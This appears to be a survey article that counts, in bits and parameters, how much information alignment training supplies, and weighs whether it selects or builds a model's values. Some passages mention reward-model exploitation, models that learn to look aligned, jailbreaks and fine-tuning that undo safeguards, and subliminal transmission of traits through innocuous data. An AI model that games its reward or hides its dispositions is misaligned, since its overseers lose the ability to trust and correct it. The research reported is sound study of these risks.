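# Information content and parameter footprint of alignment training as limits on what it can build

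## Alignment training and the argument from its small size

Alignment training follows pretraining and makes a language model behave as its developers want, which includes answering questions, following instructions, and declining dangerous requests. It uses a tiny fraction of the data that pretraining uses, and developers can often store its effect in less than 1% as many numbers as the model contains. Some researchers conclude from this that alignment training cannot give a model new values or a new character, and can only bring out one of the many that the model picked up in pretraining. If they are right, a finished assistant's values depend mostly on its pretraining text.

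### From base model to assistant

A language model is a function with a very large number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters, a little at a time, to lower the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far). This penalty is close to 0 when the model gives the true next token a probability near 1, and it becomes large as that probability approaches 0. The text includes textbooks, quarrels, fiction and advice columns, so predicting it well requires grammar, facts and some grasp of how different kinds of people write and what they would do. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model.

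A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer the user. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, and ends among fragments about plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, uses the same fact to answer the prompt, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms, and then stops.

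Developers usually begin alignment training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict the tokens of those answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model learns to continue a question with the kind of answer in the examples.

Preference labels record which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or another model, judges to be better. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements. This network gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability that response A beats response B, e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), is high when the judge preferred A. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward model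 only approximates human judgement, and heavy optimisation against it exploits its errors, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward signal can also come from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

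Lambert points to a difference between SFT and RLHF that matters for any count of information. SFT updates the model token by token towards one particular answer. RLHF updates it on whole responses, and the label records only that one response is better than another, not what the ideal response would be.

### The sizes involved

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A preference label has two possible values, so it supplies at most one bit, and a million labels supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, argues for feedback in ordinary language because an expert's written comment conveys far more information than a binary label or a single score.

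Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then aligned it with 300,000 single-turn conversations. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per conversation, the alignment data would amount to 0.06% of the pretraining text. Leading developers train far larger models on far more text.

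Size can also mean the parameter footprint, which is the number of parameters a training change takes up, or the number of bits needed to store them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter slightly, so its footprint seems to be as large as the model. Developers can instead freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to the model. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the size of such adapters at less than 1% of a model's parameters, or fewer than 30 million for a model with 3 billion.

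### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment training adds little became widely known in May 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it. "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", according to the hypothesis, and alignment then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is one part of the range of text that the model could already produce. If alignment teaches only this, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

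"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers. The researchers selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set contained about 750,000 tokens, or about one for every 87,000 parameters. They used no preference labels or reinforcement learning.

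Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to sixteen times as many training examples did not improve quality, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

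The dialogue test comes closest to showing selection. LIMA could hold a multi-turn conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples was one. However, it lost track within three exchanges in 6 conversations out of 10. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the base model already had the ability.

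The headline percentages should be read with care because they count ties as successes. The judges strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons. One forum writer, in *MetaAI*, called the paper misleading. Lambert objects more broadly that many papers after the release of ChatGPT seemed to match RLHF with a little fine-tuning, but later work repeatedly found that a strong model needs RLHF and related methods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to vague uses of "knowledge" and "capabilities" in the original wording, which they replace with a definition based on the shortest program that does a task.

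The larger difficulty for alignment is that the hypothesis is about formats. Whether a model will refuse to help with a poisoning, or tell the truth when a lie would please, depends on its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. LIMA offers little evidence on these. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples paired a prompt containing some toxic or malicious content with an answer that partly or fully declined. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It recommended Benadryl to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

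### The argument in four premises

The argument about alignment training generalises the hypothesis from formats to dispositions. Its last line is really the conclusion:

1. Alignment training supplies few bits.
2. Its effect fits in few parameters.
3. A change that small cannot build a complex disposition.
4. So alignment training selects among options that pretraining has already produced.

Selection here means that training makes the model use a mechanism or disposition the base model already contains, while construction means that training creates a new one.

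Premises 1 and 2 can each hold without the other, though people often conflate them. Zhou and colleagues trained all 65 billion parameters of a model on very little data. A developer could equally train a tiny adapter on a vast dataset, and the adapter would be too small to store most of the information in the data. The tighter limit caps what the training can add. Testing premise 1 requires counting bits, which the next two sections do, first for preference labels and demonstrations and then for reward signals. The section on how few parameters a trained change needs covers premise 2. The shortest-program measure, which has its own section after that, applies to both premises because it puts a small dataset and a small adapter on a single scale.

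The argument is persuasive because of premise 3, which starts from sound arithmetic. A message of k bits can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, so twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item from about a million. If a certain character would take a billion bits to describe from scratch, a million yes-or-no preference labels cannot describe it. If the finished model has that character anyway, nearly all of the description must have come from elsewhere, most obviously from the base model.

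The small size of alignment training does not imply that the base model already contained the character. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi on a computer that has never stored them. The program can be short because the computer supplies the arithmetic. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that alignment training is more like looking up an entry than running such a program. The section on whether a small change can build something new addresses this question. The next section, on whether changes in character are selected or built, tests the conclusion directly and discusses the persona selection model, a hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from characters the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

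### Two opposite lessons

People who accept the conclusion disagree about whether it is good news.

The hopeful reading predates LIMA. In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that any system good enough at predicting the world must contain a model of human values, because humans are part of what it has to predict. He distinguished learning these values from pointing to them inside the system, which he considered the harder step, though he hoped it would be easy too. Networks trained on other things often represent "tree" by a single neuron or direction in their internal activity, and he gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values about as simply. Later training on human feedback could then do well by using the existing representation.

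Wentworth gave the whole path only about a 10% chance of working. Feedback is always an imperfect proxy for what people want. It must be good enough to steer training towards the model of human values, yet too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the feedback process and satisfy those instead. He put the chance of meeting both conditions at 10–20%, even assuming the simple representation, and the failure he most expected was a system that had learned to look aligned.

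Beren Millidge was more confident in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge observed that a reward model is often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large language model. If such a small addition can judge responses well, the large model must already contain most of what is needed to judge them, and Millidge concluded that models learn values during pretraining with almost no extra effort. This is good evidence that pretrained models represent human values, but much weaker evidence that they will act on them. Millidge conceded this, admitting an incomplete understanding of how to instil values in an agent and warning that a policy optimised directly against a reward model may exploit its flaws.

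The small size of alignment training can also be read as a worrying sign that alignment is fragile. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares current alignment to "putting lipstick on a pig". It cites as evidence that users get around the safeguards of the most celebrated models with well-chosen prompts, and that developers can accidentally undo a model's alignment when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

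Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tried to derive this fragility from the amounts of data. They treated a language model as a device for compressing text, since better prediction of a text allows a shorter encoding of it. Their theorem concerns a model that has compressed a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then receives a little further training on a third. Performance on each of the original datasets changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times faster. Experiments on real models were consistent with this, as alignment fell rapidly at first and then much more slowly once behaviour was near that of the base model. The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It treats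 the three datasets as one mixture that the model compresses jointly, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the order may matter a good deal.

The two readings are compatible, because values could be both easy to pick out and easy to lose. If so, the practical question is where to put the effort, and some researchers favor pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that pretraining accounts for most of the computation and data, so tendencies formed then may be hard to overwrite. Minder and colleagues, who worry that late training leaves values as "a thin overlay", had a generator write short first-person moral reflections and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models that saw them only near the end kept the same priorities as models that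 never saw them.

Timing may also explain a negative result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested adding documents between pretraining and the final stages. The model's alignment scores in realistic chat and agent tasks were much the same whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. The small final stage still mattered in the work of Minder and colleagues, where the benefit shrank considerably when the 300,000 final-stage conversations did not match the character built up over 500 billion tokens.

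## How many bits preference labels and demonstrations supply

Premise 1 is that alignment training supplies few bits. Information theory lets us check this directly for labels and example answers, because it measures data by how much uncertainty they remove, not by how much disk space they take up.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x) has entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. For a variable with two values, of probability p and 1 − p, this becomes h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half, and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes certain, so a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that learning Y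 removes.

### A ceiling for preference labels

Suppose a developer shows a labeller N pairs of responses. Let D stand for the prompts and responses, L for all N labels, and V for whatever in the labeller's values settles the choices. The labels' information about V, given D, is

I(V; L | D) = H(L | D) − H(L | D, V) ≤ H(L | D) ≤ N bits.

Dropping H(L | D, V) can only raise the total, since entropy is never negative. The last step holds because each label has at most 1 bit of entropy, and N labels together cannot have more entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. The bound also applies to the trained weights. They depend on the base model, D, L and random numbers independent of V, and processing cannot add information about V that the labels lacked.

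The ceiling drops further when the model can already guess the labels. If it predicts the labeller's choices with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, each label supplies 0.29 bits on average. An unexpected label supplies 4.3 bits, but only one label in 20 is unexpected.

People also label inconsistently, so a set of 100,000 labels supplies less than its maximum of 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kB. If each label matches the labeller's stable preference only 75% of the time, and the model initially assigns equal probability to each response being preferred, a label supplies 1 − h(0.75), or about 0.19 bits. The whole set then supplies about 2.4 kB, the size of a 400-word note in plain text.

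The 75% is in the range of published figures, but those measure how often annotators agree with each other rather than with a shared preference. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 73% between annotators on general instructions and 76% on summaries. Two people who each match a shared preference 84% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). If the 73% arises this way, each label carries about 0.37 bits and the set about 4.6 kB, which is double the estimate based on 75% but still tiny.

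Real datasets give the same picture. The table uses sizes that Shen and colleagues report, beside the worked example.

| Preference data | Labels | Ceiling at 1 bit each | At 0.19 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT reward model | 16,000 | 2 kB | 0.4 kB |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,000 | 8 kB | 1.5 kB |
| Worked example | 100,000 | 12.5 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Llama 2 | 2.9 million | 363 kB | 68 kB |

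The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB at two bytes each. The maximum information its preference labels could carry is nearly 40,000 times smaller.

Reward models seem to need only part of this. Shen and colleagues trained them on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a varied set of tests. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, were usually enough, and more data sometimes made the results worse. They also flipped 30% of the labels at random, which leaves each label with at most 0.12 bits. The reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, though guessing alone would give 50% accuracy. They did this well because the noise moved their predicted probabilities towards one half but usually not across it. Many labels in a large preference set apparently carry the same information.

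### Demonstrations carry more

Supervised fine-tuning supplies whole answers, so each example can carry much more information than a preference label. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so the model's total prediction loss on a text, measured in bits, is the length of a compressed copy. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, uses the total loss over the first pass through a training set as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. Later passes do not count, since the model has already seen the tokens. The loss is usually around 1 bit per token, though it varies with the model and the text.

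At 1 bit per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to about 750,000 bits, or 94 kB. The answers alone come to about 86 kB, over half of it from wikiHow articles. An average LIMA example supplies up to 750 bits, as much as 750 perfectly consistent labels or nearly 4,000 labels at 0.19 bits. Pretraining supplies far more. At the same rate, the 500 billion tokens that Minder and colleagues used for pretraining come to more than 60 GB, and the true figure is higher because an untrained model predicts badly.

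LIMA's 13 refusals supplied only about half a kilobyte of its 94 kB, if they were as long as the average answer that the researchers wrote, 334 tokens. That is too little to define what is dangerous, so most of the distinction between dangerous and safe requests must have come from the base model, which may have responded safely to some of the sensitive prompts without any fine-tuning.

Memorising a dataset is also more than alignment requires. What matters is how much of the information carries over to new prompts, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob hold identical copies of a model and that Bob has the inputs but not the labels. Alice sends each label in a code based on the model's current prediction, and both then train on it in the same way before she sends the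 next. A label that the model expects costs few bits. At the end Bob has the trained model, and the bits that Alice sent are the sum of the losses on first exposure. Excess description length subtracts what the finished model would still need to encode the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = (sum of first-exposure losses) − n × (final loss per example on new data).

Suppose encoding 750,000 tokens takes an average of 1.05 bits per token during the first training pass, and the finished model needs 1.00 on new text of the same kind. The model has then learned 0.05 × 750,000 = 37,500 generalisable bits, or 4.7 kB, whereas memorising the data would have taken about 98 kB. Random binary labels take 1 bit each to encode both during and after training, so their EDL is near zero however many there are.

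This measure can help distinguish selection from construction. *Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used it to compare capabilities that a model already had with ones that it had to learn. Eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a few bits in a single example were enough. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following, and controlled experiments linked the difference to the model's prior knowledge. If dispositions behave like capabilities, a character that appears after a few kilobytes of training was probably already in the model. However, the tasks measured capabilities, and dispositions, which concern what a model tends to do, may not behave the same way.

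### What the label count leaves out

The limit of N bits applies only to the information the labels add to the prompts and responses. The training data also includes the prompts and responses themselves, which can carry much more information than the labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which each pair moves the weights along g_w − g_l. Here g_w is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the winning response, and g_l is the same for the losing one. Each direction has one number for every trainable parameter. The two responses and the current model fix the line along which the weights move, and the label determines only which way they move along it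 and, through the current margin, how far.

Whether the response texts add anything new depends on who wrote them. If the model in training wrote both responses, as in standard RLHF, the texts reflect its own random sampling and contain no outside knowledge. If a stronger model or a person wrote them, they act partly as demonstrations. With 100,000 pairs and 300 tokens per response, training processes 60 million tokens. At 1 bit per token, that is 7.5 MB, 600 times the most the labels can supply.

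What the labels can teach also depends on where the responses come from. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes the standard method of fitting a score to each response, which reward models use. It proves that if winners and losers come independently from two sources, the best-fitting score is log(p₊/p₋), the log of how much likelier the winning source is to produce the response than the losing source. A developer who pairs answers from a "good" generator with answers from a "bad" one therefore teaches the difference between the generators, and makes the important decisions when choosing them, before any labels exist.

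*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, meaning the ways its paired responses differ, from the preferences its annotators express. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, no number of labels can show whether people prefer traditional ones. The paper compares two datasets whose creators gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled from 21 models, responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, which prompted one model for answers with diverse values, responses differed in content, such as how much weight they gave to the environment.

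Who does the labelling also matters. Annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred responses that declined violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, a refusal cut a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. A designer's choices can supply more bits than the labels themselves, because picking one pair out of a million candidates takes up to 20 bits and labelling it takes one.

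A label also omits its reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks for medical advice. An annotator might want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to calm the user down, and the best response depends on how the annotator ranks these aims. The label records only the outcome, so the model has to infer the ranking. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could learn a ranking close to that of the human annotators, but that RLHF did not reliably pass it on to the language model, so some of the few bits in the labels are lost.

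### When a written constitution generates the labels

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares responses using a written list of principles. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic described the model as drawing one principle at a time, so it used each principle many times but never all of them together.

When a model labels the pairs by following a written constitution, the limit is lower still. Once the labelling model, the pairs and the random draws are fixed, the constitution fully determines the labels, so they cannot contain more information than it does. A constitution of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kB as plain text. A million labels made from it could take up to 125 kB, but they add at most 6 kB to what was already in the labelling model. If that model is also the one being trained, the constitution is the only source of outside information.

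Training on those labels can still change the model a great deal. Shannon's measure doesn't include the work of computing, so a conclusion adds no information for anyone who could have worked it out. A base model may be able to tell which of two answers is more honest without tending to write honest ones, and training can turn that judgement into a habit while supplying hardly any new bits. The bit count can't settle whether the habit should be described as selected or constructed.

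*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from human labels to a constitution, to see how short a constitution could replace the labels. A language model proposes principles that would explain individual choices. The method then groups similar principles, tests each against the data and keeps the best. The paper measures how many of the original choices a model reproduces when given this short list.

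On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with human preferences, a constitution written from 65 comparisons did no better than GPT-4o with no principles, so the labels added little to what GPT-4o already knew. The researchers then reversed every label to create preferences the model would resist. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them. When the principles were written from 324 comparisons, it matched 34% without them and 61% with them. These are large gains from a few sentences, but a one-bit instruction to reverse its usual choice would have done better, matching about 73% of the reversed labels by the first set of figures. Even a complete reversal of preferences can have a very short description relative to a model that already has a view of good answers.

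Movva and colleagues later measured how much a short description of preferences loses. For each dataset, they trained a small network to find 32 features that distinguish paired responses, with about four active in any one pair. They used these features to predict which response was preferred and compared the results with those of a full reward model, using a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so on average the readable features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. The features also matched 60% of the explanations that annotators had written for their own choices, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

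The lists reproduce individual labels less well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used up to 30 principles for each pairing of a dataset and a model, across three datasets and six models. The principles reproduced 64.5% of held-out labels, and 65.5% after the researchers refined the wording. Accuracy of 65% provides only about 0.07 bits per label, roughly a third of what a label with 75% reliability provides. Some of the labels the lists fail to reproduce are noise, but the results of the stronger reward models show that the lists also miss real preferences.

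What the lists capture depends partly on the method and model used to apply them. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles either to a language model, which judged each pair as a whole, or to a simple vote in which each principle counted once. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with refined principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for one model asked twice. A constitution is short because the model applying it has already learned what "honest" or "polite" means, and different models learn slightly different meanings. This supports the idea that alignment relies on pretraining. It also means that the length of a constitution, in words or bits, understates what the finished model needs to follow it.

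### A limit that more labels cannot lift

Each preference label supplies little information, and collecting more labels does not always solve the problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves this even for a labeller who never makes mistakes and can compare any two responses, with no limit on the number of comparisons.

A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose a model has three ways of answering and must use the same one for three questions, because it cannot tell in advance which question it faces. Method A earns 1 point on each of the first two questions and 0 on the last. Method B earns 0, 0 and 1. Method C earns 0.9 on all three. C has the highest total, with 2.7 points against 2 for A and 1 for B. But a labeller comparing C with A prefers A on two questions out of three, and the usual way of combining such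 votes selects A, because A's lead of 0.1 on each of the first two questions counts as much as C's lead of 0.9 on the last.

The theorem generalises this. For any pretrained model and any method of training on preference labels, there is some goal on which the trained model does worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of internal methods, or circuits, available to the model. Giving each response a numerical score avoids the problem, even if the scores are noisy, but each score supplies few bits, as the next section shows.

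The theorem describes the worst case, which real goals may not reach, but Zhao and colleagues give a practical example. A model that often checks and corrects its own reasoning looks slightly worse on questions where it did not need to, so preference labels discourage the habit even though it helps a lot on the others. Preference labels may well discourage caution too, since it makes responses slightly worse in most conversations and matters a great deal in a few.

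However, the proof does not support premise 3, because it assumes what that premise is meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues model alignment training as learning to route each question to a circuit that the model acquired in pretraining, which rules out new circuits from the start. Their theorem therefore shows what follows if training only selects among existing circuits. They cite evidence for this assumption, including reinforcement learning that works with a single example and reasoning behaviours already present in base models.

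### The same data can teach different models different things

All these counts depend on the model that receives the data. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each preference pair helped or harmed a model on held-out pairs and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. When they chose the training data separately for each model, they used only 50% to 64% of the pairs and raised the average win rate by 13.6% compared with training on all of them.

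Subliminal learning is a stranger case, in which a model picks up a trait from training data with no mention of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), for example, told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned "student" models on the numbers alone, and some came to favour cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models from Alibaba and Google. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when teacher and student had different base models.

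This stays within the ceiling on bits. A preference for one animal among a thousand takes only about 10 bits to specify, and thousands of number lists can easily hold that much. But a person cannot always tell from reading the data what it will teach. Small regularities in the numbers push a student's weights towards the teacher's if the two models share starting weights, but they don't convey the preference to a person or to a model from another family.

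How the trait survives further training was unclear until Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, traced it in models with around a billion parameters or fewer. Xu trained one copy of a model on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls and another on numbers from a neutral teacher. Training software usually keeps a running average of recent updates, known as the first moment, which influences the next update. Xu copied only this average from the first model into the second. The second model's outputs did not change immediately, but as it trained further on data unrelated to owls, its weights drifted in the direction set by the owl data.

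The eventual effect on behaviour depended on later training. Xu put the same stored difference through three designed courses of further training, and the measured preference for owls fell by 0.66 in one, barely changed in another and rose by 0.66 in the third. The symmetry is expected, because Xu designed the opposing courses to push in opposite directions. But the direction also varied in 42 runs with ordinary random data, where the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the phenomenon to low-rank adapters, and Xu's language-model experiments with owls also used one. However, Xu found the same carrying mechanism in small digit-recognition networks trained without adapters. Nobody has shown that a trait as complex as honesty can be transmitted this way.

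## How many bits a reward signal supplies

Preference labels are limited in number, but a model can train against a reward signal for millions of episodes. In each episode, the model samples one response to a prompt and receives a score for it. The response may be thousands of tokens long, but only the score depends on what the developers want, and it is usually a single number. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies far fewer bits than one might expect from the amount of text it generates.

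### The policy-gradient update

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score well. Write p_θ(τ) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the response τ, and R(τ) for the reward. The average reward is J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ), summed over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of J into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

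∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)].

Developers can estimate this by sampling some responses and scoring them, without ever showing the model a good one. In practice they replace R(τ) with the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than average. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since ∇log p_θ(τ) averages to zero, and it makes the estimate less noisy. One episode then contributes the update

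G = S × Adv, where S = ∇log p_θ(τ).

S has one number for every trainable parameter and points in the direction that makes this response more probable. Adv is a single number that sets how far the weights move along S and whether they move forwards or backwards.

Most of the experiments below use a variant called GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

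### At most one bit per episode

G contains as many numbers as there are trainable parameters, so it looks rich in information. John Schulman and Thinking Machines showed that very little of it concerns the reward. Treat the reward function R as unknown, since developers could have chosen many different scoring rules. The information that one update gives about their choice, once we know the current weights and the training history, obeys

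I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

The left-hand inequality holds because S and Adv determine G, and processing cannot add information. S alone carries no information about R because it depends only on the current model and the random numbers that picked the response, so the model would have sampled the same response under any reward function. Any information about R must therefore come from Adv, which cannot carry more bits than its entropy.

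A reward of 0 or 1 supplies at most 1 bit, however large the model, and a score with B possible values supplies at most log₂ B bits. In GRPO, each advantage depends on the other responses in the group and can take more than two values, but k binary rewards determine all k advantages, so the group still supplies at most k bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives an upper bound of k × H(R) bits for a prompt with k sampled responses, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward.

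In one of its own experiments, Thinking Machines counted 320,000 bits, or 40 kB, from about 10,000 maths problems with 32 samples each. The smallest LoRA adapter for that model, of rank 1, has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 samples each. Those 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kB. That ceiling is only about seven times the 94 kB in LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, counted at 1 bit per token.

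The answer key can reduce this limit further. An automatic checker's reward depends only on the response and the known answer, so the rewards can't supply more information than the key and the checking rule contain, however many episodes are run. If those 10,000 problems all had whole-number answers from 0 to 999, which take 10 bits each, the key would hold 100,000 bits, less than a third of the limit set by the number of episodes.

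Predictable rewards supply even less information. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit from each episode, but at a success rate of 1 in 100 it gets 0.08 bits, and at 1 in 1,000 about 0.01. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never succeeds learns nothing, because the advantage then has no entropy. With 32 samples per problem and a success rate of 1%, about 72% of problems produce only failures. Under GRPO, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group does not change the weights.

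### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to policy gradients with one score at the end of each episode, and Thinking Machines notes that it may not hold for other kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-based methods, which train the system to predict what it will observe, could extract much more information from an episode. Scoring every token would also raise the bound, which would then grow in proportion to the length of the response, according to *sft v rl* (2025), an online note on the same calculation. Fine-tuning on only the successful responses doesn't raise it, because filtering still supplies only one yes-or-no decision per response.

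The step that removes S can also fail. When an agent runs its own code and reads the error messages, or searches the web, its responses depend on text from outside the model. S then carries information about the world that the one-bit count leaves out. This omission matters more as developers train agents on long tasks with many such observations.

### When human preferences supply the reward

In RLHF, the limit on how much information the labels supply also applies to the policy (the model in training), because the reward model's scores only pass on information from the labels. With 100,000 labels, that limit is 12.5 kB, whether the developer runs ten thousand episodes or ten million. New labels on new responses would raise it.

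More episodes supply more information about the reward model, whose scores reflect both its labels and what pretraining taught the underlying language model about accuracy, tone and rudeness. Two companies that fit different pretrained models to the same 100,000 labels would get different scores on prompts unlike any in the set, and their policies would come to behave differently on those prompts. If the reward model and the policy share a base model, the policy probably gains little new information from that pretraining, but a larger or different reward model could pass on distinctions that the policy never learned. A trait that appears after RLHF may therefore come from the reward model's pretraining rather than the policy's.

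The reward signal also transmits the reward model's mistakes, so a long training run can keep supplying bits while the responses get worse by the labellers' standards.

### The same adapter, trained by examples and by rewards

A model may store far less than the ceilings for demonstrations and rewards allow. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much a model stores in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They attached an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to a small Alibaba model with half a billion and trained it on 2,000 three-digit additions. One version learned from the correct answers by SFT, and the other learned by GRPO, with 8 sampled answers per prompt and a reward of 1 for each correct one. Both made three passes through the prompts. The model solved 77% of unseen additions before training, 94% after GRPO, and between 93.5% and 96% after SFT.

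To measure how much an adapter had stored about its particular training examples, the researchers counted the bits it saved when encoding the training answers and subtracted the bits it saved on 2,000 unseen ones. They then subtracted the same difference for control adapters, which had trained on other additions and so could not have stored anything about either set. SFT had stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57. The control figure for SFT varied by 36 bits from run to run, so the three-to-one ratio is only approximate.

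Both numbers are very small. SFT retained about a tenth of a bit per example. GRPO sampled 48,000 answers, whose rewards could have supplied up to 48,000 bits. The base model could already add fairly well, so training mostly corrected errors and the answer format, and those corrections apply to every sum.

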